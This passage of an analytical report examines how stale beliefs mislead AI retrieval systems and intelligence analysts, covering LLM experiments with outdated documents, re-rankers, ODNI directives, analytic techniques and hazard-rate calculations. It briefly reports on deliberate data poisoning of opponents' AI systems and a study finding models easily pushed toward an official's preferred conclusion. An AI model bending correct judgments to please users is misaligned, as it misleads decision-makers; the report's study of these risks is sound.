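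In medicine, a neutral statement that gave only the year and the old advice overturned 30 per cent of the correct answers from a small Llama model and 37 per cent from a small Qwen model. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their training, the rates rose to 66 and 75 per cent. These higher rates partly reflect the models following the instruction. But developers would naturally include such an instruction, because retrieval is meant to override old training with newer information.

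With that instruction, rates across four open models and all four subjects ranged from 17 to 91 per cent. Software answers were the most resistant, and larger models were not consistently safer. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 on its own answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly in every subject. One old document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, although the last three samples are small. The rate for questions about a rival's intentions could fall anywhere in that range.

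Recognising that a document was old did not always prevent a wrong answer. In a separate prompt, the small Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical statements as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated statements, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without them.

A real search often returns old and new documents together, a situation Ouyang and colleagues tested. They scored models by subtracting the share of wrong or misleading answers from the share of correct ones. Llama 3.1 70B, a fairly large open model, scored 88 with one current passage and six irrelevant ones. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, its score fell to 64, even though the prompt included today's date, each document's date and an instruction to prefer the most current information. If the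 search found only the outdated passage, models often gave confident wrong answers, whereas with no useful passage they tended to answer that they didn't know.

The order of the passages also mattered, but the better order depended on the model. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama scored 84 when the current one came first and 61 when it came last, while a small Qwen model scored 8 and 62. If a ministry or army changes suppliers, an order chosen for the old model could make the problem worse with the new one.

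### Dates and end dates

Those experiments compare documents with different content, so they can't show whether a model takes dates into account or just follows the document it is given. Ahmed and colleagues therefore designed a test that kept the document the same. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources clearly showed when the old advice stopped applying. They gave each model the same old statement, question and pair of possible answers twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The old advice was still valid on the earlier date but not on the later one.

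A model that understood this would give the old answer the first time and the new answer the second. The researchers measured the gap between the two:

gap = rate of old answers while the advice is valid − rate of old answers after it has ended

A gap of 100 percentage points means the model switched every time, and a gap of zero means the change of date made no difference overall. In two other versions of the test, the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

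| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, the two larger models made the right switch in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. Once the prompt stated the end date, they made it in 47 to 50. The smaller models improved much less.

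In the larger models, the researchers also replaced the part of the internal calculation that corresponded to the later date with the part from the earlier date. The model's preference moved back towards the old answer. The same operation around the document's own date had almost no effect. The components involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so the models seem to be checking whether one date falls before another, not using a separate mechanism for detecting outdated information.

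Stating when the old advice expired makes the task much easier, because a model with two answers to choose from can reject the expired one without knowing any medicine. Without that information, the document's date and today's date may not be enough for anyone to tell whether the advice is still current. If the advice changed after a model's training ended, the model can't learn of the change just from knowing that the document is from 2019 and that it is now 2026. Better reasoning about dates would not tell it when the old advice stopped being true.

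Dates still help somewhat. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked models who held a position on a certain date and supplied a paragraph about who held it at a different time. Removing the dates from paragraphs that were too recent for the question reduced GPT-4o's correct answers from 57 to 46 per cent, and the model copied the wrong name from the paragraph far more often.

In that study, text from too late a date reduced accuracy by an average of 48 per cent across five models, while text from too early a date reduced it by 18 per cent. The British official's problem is closer to the case of older text. The effect of later text would matter to an analyst who asked what Iran's policy had been in 2021, perhaps to review an old decision, and was given the 2026 policy instead. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers had GPT-4o write the paragraphs to fit each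 question closely. Paragraphs from an ordinary search reduced accuracy less for most of the models, mainly because many of the paragraphs were irrelevant.

### Ranking newer documents first

Another option is to catch old documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, which is software that reorders the results of a search. For each of the top four documents it calculated

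score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text says that it replaces something older

The recency term ran from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The researchers gave the search one current and two outdated documents for each question, and tested a small Qwen model and GPT-4o with the search results in medicine and law.

When the dates were correct, the re-ranker lowered the overturned rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, a real but limited gain. GPT-4o's rate in law fell from 70 to 61 per cent. Without dates, the changes were small and one of the four rates rose slightly. When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any subject, so it did worse than a search that ignored dates. Reprints and new articles that repeat old claims have the same kind of misleading date, even when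 nobody has made an error.

### Changes that nobody announces

A medical authority that withdraws a guideline normally publishes a replacement, and people can look up the date of the change. Some state commitments also end with a published replacement, as Russia's old nuclear doctrine did. Storing an end date with the old document would probably prevent many mistakes about these commitments.

When a state changes its intentions, its rivals seldom get a new document to replace the old ones. In October 1972 Sadat decided to fight a smaller war, but Israel received a clear account of this only on the night before the attack. With a modern retrieval system, Israeli analysts in September 1973 could have found Marwan's documents from 1971 and the later Israeli assessments that relied on them. A re-ranker that favoured recent material would have put the later assessments first. These would have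 looked like new evidence about Egypt, although they mostly showed that Israeli analysts had not changed their minds.

Favouring new documents can also exclude old ones that are still valid. A seventy-year-old alliance treaty may be fully in force, while yesterday's headline may exaggerate an official's remark. In the *HoH* experiment, penalising older pages lost many of the current ones, even though it used Wikipedia articles, where the newest version is usually correct. In diplomacy, the most recent statement may come from someone with no authority to change the policy.

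An analyst could add an end date by hand, but public sources do not show when the missile cap ended, and a large model would probably apply even a wrong date. Ahmed and colleagues did not test conditions such as "valid while Khamenei is leader", which would often be easier to write than a date. Such a condition would have shown in March that the cap needed fresh confirmation. The system would still have needed a source for that confirmation, and a search of public documents could not have provided it if the decision was secret.

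### Corrupted data

Supplying current documents helps only if no one has tampered with them. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026) warns that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting an opponent's data a possible military strategy. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting military decision-support systems that depend on more data than their users can check item by item.

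*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the People's Liberation Army trains its forces to feed false data into an opponent's systems and to notice when their own machines are wrong. According to Defense One (2025), recent guidance covers how Chinese units should collect, label and track data from start to finish. Similar records could help an advisory system by showing where a claim came from and whether several reports share a source.

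Much of the public discussion concerns false images and disguised vehicles, which are only loosely related to beliefs about intentions. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that hostile material in the data used to train AI models is a harder problem. It adds that civilian researchers have documented this repeatedly, but that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered it in its own systems.

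A state that wants to hide a change of plan may not have to falsify any data. It can keep repeating an assurance that used to be true, and each repetition will give the outdated belief a newer date. Egypt may have done something similar in 1973, with a human audience. Software that counts repetitions as confirmation, or that ranks documents only by recency, would make the tactic more effective. Provenance records would not expose it, because the statements would be authentic and come from the right officials.

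According to a post in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* series, international humanitarian law rarely covers corrupting data in peacetime, even if the harm appears later in a war, because it applies to armed conflict and not to preparation for it. Human rights law may cover some cases, particularly where the effects on civilian systems are foreseeable, but it leaves much of this interference unregulated.

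## How do intelligence services date, review and withdraw their judgments?

American intelligence agencies have published rules that require analysts to disclose the age of their evidence when they issue a judgment, but the rules set no date for reviewing that judgment.

### What American analysts must disclose

Most of the requirements come from two directives of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced a 2007 version. Later amendments gave more independence to the official who hears analysts' complaints and required annual training, but did not change the standards. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the agencies' public website.

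Directive 203 lists the "age and continued currency" of information among the things analysts should describe about their sources. They should state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what would follow if that assumption were wrong. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change the judgment. They should also compare each major judgment with earlier published analysis and explain what new information or reasoning led to it.

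This duty to explain changes has an exception for recurring reports, such as daily updates in a crisis. Analysts must mention changes in these reports but need not confirm that their other judgments still stand. This saves space, but even after fifty such reports, a reader can't tell whether analysts re-examined an unmentioned judgment or left it alone. An advisory system should therefore not count a report as fresh confirmation of a judgment it doesn't mention.

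Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add an endnote with the publication date of every source a judgment depends on. If the information dates from a very different time than the publication, they must say so, and they should cite the most original source they can use. An analyst who follows these rules is less likely to mistake a reprinted interview for a new one, or to count three reports of it as three sources.

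Agencies remove this sourcing information from products they release to the public, so a commercial language model trained on those products would learn the judgments without the dates of the evidence. In an urgent crisis, analysts may also publish without full sourcing, but they must add the missing sources and reissue the product within 30 days.

### Updating a national estimate

National Intelligence Estimates give senior American policymakers the agencies' joint view of how events are likely to develop. The National Intelligence Council says special estimates, like the one on Cuba in September 1962, are written at shorter notice and usually address a narrower question. Directive 206 says an estimate can have a time horizon, "a period for which the judgments remain valid". This is the closest either directive comes to an expiry date, but it only affects how long an agency must keep its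 source information. Nobody has to review the estimate when the period ends, or if a leader dies before then.

When important evidence arrived before the next estimate was due, the agencies could send a short update, called a memorandum to holders, to the people who had the earlier estimate. *Memorandum to Holders of National Intelligence Estimate 11–8–64*, a declassified 1965 text in the State Department's historical collection, updated the previous October's estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles. Analysts had since identified about 125 new single-missile silos, so construction was going faster than they had expected.

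| Launchers in service | Estimate of October 1964 | Memorandum of 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1965 | 235–260 | About 225 |
| Mid-1966 | 285–320 | 350–400 |
| Mid-1967 | 330–395 | Almost certainly more, but no new figure |
| Within five years | 400–700 | Too early to revise |

The figure for mid-1965 fell because the most advanced of the new silos would not be ready until late that year. The memorandum also gave the due date of the next full estimate and recorded that the Air Force's intelligence chief still disagreed with the long-term figure. He had projected 600 to 900 launchers by mid-1970.

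The analysts left the five-year figure unchanged because the construction did not show how far Soviet leaders meant to go. They said only that they did not yet know enough to change the figure, so the memorandum did not confirm it. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 launchers, so even the Air Force projection was too low.

Reviews of this kind also need staff. *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (Intelligence Online, November 2026) reported that the CIA was reluctant to lend people to the National Intelligence Council and that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was struggling to find analysts.

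### Withdrawing a judgment

Neither directive explains how to withdraw a judgment, and agencies can withdraw one for reasons unrelated to its age. The CIA (2026) announced on 20 February that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 reports to be retracted or substantially revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds published over the past decade. An internal review also found that they fell short of the agency's standards. The CIA said that they had not been independent of political considerations and did not describe them as out of date.

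Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, argues that the retractions were themselves political. One of the retracted reports, from 2021, judged that women were becoming important recruiters and propagandists for violent white supremacist movements. Stabile thinks this judgment has held up, citing Dallas Humber, who recruited and produced propaganda for the Terrorgram Collective and was sentenced to 30 years in prison in 2025. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, objected that decisions about analytic standards must be made by intelligence professionals (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026).

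If Stabile is right, a system that took "retracted" to mean "false" or "out of date" would have discarded a sound judgment. To avoid this, it would need a record of who withdrew the report and why.

### Checking the assumptions behind a red line

Analysts test old beliefs with a technique called the key assumptions check. They write down a judgment and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including unstated premises. For each premise, they ask what evidence supports it, how old that evidence is and what could have made the premise false since then. They then look for new evidence on the weakest premises and revise the judgment if necessary.

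For example, suppose that in 2022 analysts judged an invented country, Norland, "very likely" to use force if a neighbour let foreign troops use the port of Sund. Under Directive 203, "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95 per cent. In 2026 another analyst checks the judgment.

| What must be true | Evidence | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Norland's president is committed to the red line | The president's speech in 2022 | Doubtful: a new president took office in 2025 and has not mentioned it |
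| Troops at Sund would threaten Norland's submarines | The submarines' base in 2021 was across the strait | No longer true: Norland moved them in 2024 |
| Norland has the forces to attack | Satellite images from last month | Still true |
| "Foreign troops" includes engineers and trainers | None; the analysts of 2022 assumed it | Never established |

The check shows that one premise has expired, one may have expired, and one never had any support. It doesn't provide a new probability, and the analyst would be wrong to conclude that Norland no longer cares about Sund. The analyst could fairly revise the judgment to say that Norland could still attack, that its main known reason for attacking has gone, and that nobody has evidence of the new president's view. The most recent evidence is about Norland's forces, so an analyst who looked only at the date of the newest source would have missed the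 problem.

### Indicators, rival explanations and official dissent

Analysts next choose indicators that would help settle the doubtful premises. A good indicator is much more likely under one explanation than under another. For example, if the new president still held to the red line, Norland might protest when a few foreign engineers arrived at Sund. A naval exercise would be a poor indicator if Norland held one every spring. Analysts should list the indicators in advance, because almost any event can seem to fit the existing view after the fact. Someone also has to watch for each indicator; in 1973, Israel had listening devices but left them mostly unused.

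Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed another technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts first list the possible explanations and the relevant evidence, then make a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. They rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well. Next they count only the inconsistent ratings and rank the explanation with the fewest first. Finally, they test how much the result depends on a few pieces of evidence, report their conclusions and list indicators to watch.

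Counting only the evidence against an explanation can rank an unsupported explanation above a well-supported one. Suppose four reports strongly support the view that Norland would fight over Sund and one strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. No report supports the view that Norland would only protest, and one mildly contradicts it, for a score of −1. The method ranks the protest view higher. The basic table also gives a report from 2022 the same weight as one from last week unless the analyst marks the older one down.

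Israel tried a more permanent remedy after 1973. Its military intelligence service set up a small unit, known by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra* ("the opposite is likely"), whose officers argue against the prevailing assessment. They can send their papers to senior leaders without approval from the department they are criticising. This protects dissenters from the analysts' superiors, but leaders may learn to ignore people whose job is to disagree. If the unit would have written a contrary paper whatever the evidence, readers learn nothing from the fact that it wrote one and have to judge the argument itself. The unit also has to keep its staff and influence in quiet years, and it had lost much of both before October 2023.

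### Tests of the techniques

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a randomised test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half the analysts had half a day of training in the method before the task, and the rest had it afterwards. All had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Under Bayes's rule, the most probable tribe had a 46 per cent chance and the next had a 31 per cent chance.

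| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how much the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

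The training made analysts much more likely to question their assumptions, which is what a check for stale beliefs requires, but it did not make them more accurate. Only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Most also ignored the tribes' shares of the population, which the method has no step for considering. When judging an old commitment, the equivalent mistake would be to ignore how long such commitments usually last. Of the 68 indicators the trained analysts listed, 27 were weak because they could have supported or undermined the conclusion, depending on circumstances.

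The experiment was small, and the analysts averaged only 14 months' experience. The captured man's tribe stayed the same throughout, so the task couldn't show whether the method helps people notice that a belief is out of date. An earlier study of 24 people by Lehner and others came closer to testing this, because its later evidence supported an explanation that the first evidence had contradicted. According to Dhami and colleagues, the method in that study reduced bias among people without analytic experience but not among those with some, and it did not appear to make participants more willing to change their minds.

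In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2023) point out that earlier evaluations used numerical evidence that participants could assume was accurate. Real reports vary in reliability. Dhami and colleagues had already argued that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to do better with a messy one. That seems reasonable, but analysts facing many unsorted reports might still benefit from writing out the alternatives.

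The agencies adopted the method before they had much evidence that it worked. A US government manual listed it in 2009, and a British defence ministry handbook did so in 2013. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a text that teaches the method, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". The British handbook changes the scoring, so its readers may be using a different method under the same name. Dhami and colleagues suggest better-tested alternatives. One is to imagine how you would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. Another is a training game that reduced people's bias for at least two months.

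Dhami and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether structured techniques in general work. Their results aren't evidence for or against an assumptions check used on its own. The main reasons to use one are that it takes little effort and prompts analysts to ask the right questions about old evidence.

### Forecasters who update often

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence on how often people should revise their views. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast world events between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They used 481 questions, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time before a question closed, and the researchers scored each day's forecast with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no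 question this is

score = 2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability the person gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

The most accurate people revised their forecasts often and in small steps. The researchers measured each person's habits on one set of questions and used them to predict accuracy on another, where lower scores are better. A typical untrained forecaster scored 0.36. Someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question would score about 0.33, compared with 0.39 for someone who made 1.1. Someone whose changes averaged 10 percentage points would also score about 0.33, compared with 0.39 for someone whose changes averaged 31 points. The pattern held whether the status quo continued or changed.

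These habits seem to matter for different reasons. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no more accurate than other people's, but their final forecasts were the most accurate, which is consistent with their picking up new information. People who made small changes had more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with changes 20 to 30 per cent larger, scores improved by only 0.3 per cent on average. A poor forecaster therefore can't expect to improve just by making smaller revisions.

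People who often re-entered the same probability were slightly less accurate. The effect did not appear among the tournament's top performers, but it is another reason to be wary of confirmations without new evidence.

Training can also change how people update their forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned about half the forecasters to an hour of training in using base rates, combining information and revising forecasts. The training improved accuracy by roughly 8 to 10 per cent, and the researchers report in Scientific American that trained forecasters updated more often and in smaller steps. The agencies had weaker evidence of a benefit than this when they adopted the analysis of competing hypotheses.

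The lesson from the tournament applies only partly to beliefs about red lines. Half the tournament questions lasted 81 days or less, and the organisers could check the answer to every one, whereas a red line may go untested for decades. Revising beliefs in small steps would also have been a mistake on the day Ali Khamenei died, when every commitment that rested on his personal word needed to be reviewed at once.

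### What software could take over

Software could do much of the routine work continuously. It could search every day for events that undermine a stated assumption, such as a change of leader, and monitor a list of indicators. It could compare a new draft with earlier judgments and mark the changes, or alert everyone who received a judgment when analysts revise it. It could also apply a scoring rule consistently, which only one of the 25 trained British analysts managed.

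There is little public evidence of agencies using AI for these checks. The AI "coworkers" that the CIA promised its analysts in April 2026 are for basic tasks. According to Pangea Research, a 2024 standard covers how analysts should document their use of AI tools in open-source work, so agencies at least expect such use. Researchers have gone further in experiments. *Before the Action* (2026) tests 15 language models on 988 cases, first having them answer directly and then having them choose from 12 structured techniques, including the analysis of competing hypotheses. Because the test rates the explanations that models propose, it is more relevant to finding alternatives than to noticing that an accepted explanation is out of date.

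A model could also write the case against an assessment every morning at almost no cost. But *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on invented data with known answers and found that the most accurate models under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push towards a different conclusion. If an official's question implies the answer they want, such a model may abandon a correct judgment or defend an outdated one. Speed is another risk. Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, warns in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed can gradually make restraint and deeper understanding harder to sustain.

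Other parts of the work depend on whether analysts can safely disagree. Software can show that the evidence for a judgment is four years old, but a person has to persuade an agency to collect more, or tell a minister that a favoured policy rests on a doubtful assumption. In 1965 the Air Force's intelligence chief could put his objection in a footnote that every reader of the memorandum would see. Today, Directive 203 allows analysts to complain within their own agency and then, in confidence, to ODNI's analytic ombuds.

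Those protections may not be enough. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, fired the two most senior officials on the National Intelligence Council. Stabile writes that a council assessment had reportedly contradicted the administration's account of links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that analysts are learning from firings and lost security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. An analyst who believes this may not pass on a software warning about an old assumption.

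## How can the risk that a belief has been overtaken be calculated?

Even when a report gives the age of its evidence, the reader must still decide how much that age matters. Zlotnick, who had taken part in CIA experiments with probability theory, described this problem in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Even an analyst who trusted Moscow's assurances in 1962 that its military aid to Cuba was defensive could not treat them as permanent, because "Governments do make new decisions and reconsider old ones". Such evidence loses value over time, and Zlotnick suggested that analysts might estimate how fast when they first read it.

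### A constant hazard rate

The simplest estimate uses a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something which has lasted until now ends. If the rate h stays constant, the probability that a belief confirmed t years ago still holds is

P(still holds) = exp(−ht)

where exp is the exponential function. The revision risk is one minus this probability. At a hazard of 5 per cent a year, a belief has a 95 per cent chance of still holding after one year, 61 per cent after ten and 50 per cent after about fourteen.

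Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, used this formula in software that planned work in a factory. They objected to most planning programs of the time, which assumed that a fact stayed true until some event made it false, because people often can't predict the event. A commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can be fairly sure it will be gone by the next journey, without knowing who will take it or when. A government can likewise expect some of a rival's old promises to have lapsed without knowing which decisions ended them.

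The rate has to suit the kind of belief. *Springdrift* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, halves its confidence in every stored fact every 30 days by default. That may suit facts about an office project, but it would cut confidence in an 18-month-old pledge to about three millionths of its starting value. *CAPTURE* (2026), which deals with assistants that remember their users' preferences, sets a separate base rate for each of three classes of belief. When the system learned the rates from data instead, the rates drifted towards a single value and the assistant became worse at following real changes in preference.

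### Events that change the odds at once

Suppose that a state has pledged not to base troops on a disputed island. All the numbers in this example are invented. Analysts last confirmed the pledge 18 months ago, and the hazard is 5 per cent a year:

exp(−0.05 × 1.5) = 0.93

Since then a new leader has taken office, and analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that the change of leader led to a reversal:

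0.93 × 0.80 = 0.74

The multiplication is correct only if the 5 per cent background rate excludes changes of leader. If analysts based that rate on how long similar pledges lasted, and new leaders had ended some of them, the calculation would count the risk from a change of leader twice. Dean and Kanazawa warned of this flaw in their own formula. One remedy is to estimate the background rate only from years in which the leader stayed the same.

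The 20 per cent figure should also vary by state, because new leaders tend to change policy less in democracies. *Interest, institutions, and the reliability of international commitments*, which covers alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001, links the early end of an alliance to a new leader whose supporters differ from the previous leader's, but only in non-democracies.

It is better to treat other events as raising the hazard rate from then on. *Premature Alliance Termination* covers 304 alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. The hazard of an early end was 53 per cent higher once a member's political institutions had changed significantly, and 88 per cent higher once its share of international power had shifted by more than a tenth. If the same 53 per cent increase applied to the island pledge, new institutions would raise its hazard rate from 5 to about 7.7 per cent a year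 for as long as they lasted. A single drop in the probability that the pledge still holds makes more sense for a new leader who reviews old promises in the first few months.

An event that might cause a change should also be treated differently from a sign that a change has happened. In 1962 President Kennedy repeatedly warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba. Zlotnick noted that an analyst applying Bayes's rule mechanically would reason that such warnings were more likely if missiles were coming, and so would raise the odds that they were. But Kennedy meant the warnings to deter Moscow, so they might have lowered those odds. Zlotnick advised analysts to estimate the effect of such events directly, and the 20 per cent used here is an estimate of that kind.

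### What silence is worth

Nobody has reported a reversal of the island pledge. Suppose analysts would have noticed one by now with probability 0.6. If the pledge still holds, silence is certain, leaving aside false reports. If the new leader has dropped it, the chance of silence is 0.4. Bayes's rule gives

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.4) = 0.88

If analysts would have noticed a reversal with probability only 0.1, the result is

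0.74 / (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.9) = 0.76

So the same silence cuts the revision risk from 26 per cent to 12 per cent in one case but only to 24 per cent in the other, because silence is weaker evidence when a change would probably have gone unreported. An article in the Illinois Times gives the example of a sports fan, who can reasonably take a lack of news to mean that a team hasn't traded its star player. The writer's friend reasoned the same way in denying that extreme world poverty had fallen, but was mistaken because the news had hardly covered the fall.

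Engineers face this problem with robots that remember where objects are. *PreSIST* (2026) explains that the robots' software, called a persistence filter, separates how belief in an object's presence fades without new data from how much each observation should change that belief. In *Which Objects Stay?* (2026), a session that provides no evidence about an object leaves the belief as it was, and the time since the last informative look keeps growing. Similarly, when an advisory system's search finds nothing because nobody had collected anything, the system should leave the belief unchanged and not reset its last-confirmed date.

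Analysts will notice a reversal only if someone reports it and they believe the report. If the probability of a report is 0.75 and the probability that analysts believe it is 0.8, the chance of noticing the reversal is 0.6. If analysts are so sure of the pledge that they would believe only one such report in five, the chance falls to 0.15. Zlotnick saw this danger in Cuba, where an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything as foolish as placing missiles there would also doubt refugees who described them.

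A system could also count silence too many times. If it applied the 0.6 separately to each of three quiet months, it would raise 0.74 to 0.98. That would be right only if a reversal that stayed secret in the first month were just as likely to come out in each later month. Many secrets either leak early or stay hidden for years, so later silence usually adds less.

Past confirmations can mislead in a similar way. *Many Steps into One* (2026) examines AI agents that add a point to a stored memory's score when it works and subtract one when it fails. A memory with a high score can therefore stay in use long after it stops being reliable. If a sound memory fails 5 per cent of the time and an outdated one 25 per cent, a failure should count about seven times as much as a success. Forty reaffirmations of a pledge may suggest that it was durable, but they are not evidence about what has happened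 since the last one.

### When a re-check pays

A re-check is worth making if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, give a formula for the value of a perfect check:

value = the smaller of q × loss and (1 − q) × gain

Here q is the revision risk, the loss is the harm from relying on a belief that no longer holds, and the gain is the benefit missed by ignoring one that still holds. The first product applies while people still rely on the belief, and the second applies once they have stopped. The value of a check is zero when q is 0 or 1, because the answer is already certain and the check can't change the decision.

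Suppose that planners currently rely on the island pledge, and that relying on it after a reversal would cause a loss of 100 units. If analysts are watching well, the probability q that the pledge has been reversed is 0.12, so a perfect check is worth 12 units. A real check, such as asking diplomats to seek a new assurance, might catch 70 per cent of reversals and be worth about 8.5 units, provided the answer arrives before the decision. It is worth making if the effort counts as a loss of 3 units and the delay as a loss of 4, but not if the decision is urgent and the delay counts as a loss of 10. If hardly anyone is watching, q is 0.24 and the same check is worth about 17 units, so it is worth making even when the decision is urgent.

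Wu and colleagues tested their rule on a small language model in a simulated world. They gave it 26 notes about paths, settings and prices, then changed some of the facts without telling it. On steps that needed the notes, the model succeeded 86 per cent of the time while the notes were true and 6 per cent after they became false. With at most 12 re-checks per hundred steps, it succeeded on 72 per cent of all relevant steps when it used the rule, 62 per cent when it re-checked at every opportunity within that limit, and 51 per cent when it never re-checked. The rule also used evidence that the model came across during its work, similar to what embassies collect in routine meetings.

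A version that re-checked facts on a fixed timetable, based on published estimates of how long they usually last, was less reliable. Its success rate fell from 68 per cent to 47 per cent once the facts began changing at other rates. The rule depends on good estimates too. When the researchers gave it badly calibrated probabilities, success fell by 13 points, more than when they removed any other part. The simulation was easier than diplomacy because the model could settle any doubt by checking directly, whereas a diplomat who asks about a secret reversal may get a false reassurance.

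### Scoring the estimates

No single outcome can show that 0.74 was wrong, since a pledge with that probability should turn out to have lapsed about one time in four. Reviewers would have to group a large number of beliefs with similar probabilities. If the system is well calibrated, about 88 per cent of the beliefs it rated at 0.88 will have held on the date of the estimate. Among 100 such beliefs, 12 lapses would be about right and 24 would be a clear sign of overconfidence. Among ten, the same rates would give about one lapse and two lapses, which are too close to tell apart.

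People's estimates are often badly calibrated. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to everything. (This version of the score is half the one used in the forecasting tournament.) Officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who didn't.

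These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, which tended to be underconfident. But in practice the invented 20 per cent and 0.6 would be judgments of the same kind, so a system that asks analysts for them should check how accurate those analysts' past estimates were. It could also ask some analysts how likely it is that a pledge still holds, and others how likely it is that the pledge has lapsed. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but when Friedman put opposite versions of questions to different officials, the averages added up to 110 per cent.

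Scoring revision risk is harder than scoring a survey, because changes are rare and some never become public. Zlotnick wrote that a situation usually changes little in a week, so researchers need many tests to get a few surprises. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk compared Bayesian and conventional warning methods on the 1969 question of whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's nuclear capability within a month. The Soviet Union did not attack, so the case could not show which method would have given better warning of a real change.

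### Few comparable cases

Medical researchers have enough recommendations to measure how long advice lasts. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* tracks 1,182 of them and finds a median life of 739 days, with large differences between types. The best records for states cover alliances. Of the 304 alliances in *Premature Alliance Termination*, 180 ended early through violation or renegotiation. The average durations it reports imply that at most about 7.5 per cent ended this way each year. An illustrative hazard of 5 per cent a year is therefore not unreasonable, at least for commitments to allies.

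Closer comparisons leave fewer past cases to calculate from. When Ali Khamenei died, Iran had replaced a supreme leader only once before, in 1989, and nobody could have calculated from that one case how likely a successor was to drop a predecessor's personal promise. An unbroken record doesn't establish the rate of change either, because a red line with a hazard of 10 per cent a year still has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. Formulas based on past turnover, such as the volatility baseline for office-holders, have the same problem with commitments that have never changed.

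Analysts could use a language model to estimate a rate where records are missing. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) describes models trained to predict how long a stated fact will remain true. Most of the facts in two of its four datasets lasted from months to decades, a plausible range for commitments too. But analysts should treat the estimate as a starting point, since a rival's private promises are unlikely to resemble the facts in the training examples.

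### Commitments that harden or weaken with age

If the hazard is constant, a forty-year-old pledge is as likely to end next year as a new one. *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (1997) examined 207 alliances and found that they seemed more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted, although some people expect old commitments to be safer because institutions grow up around them.

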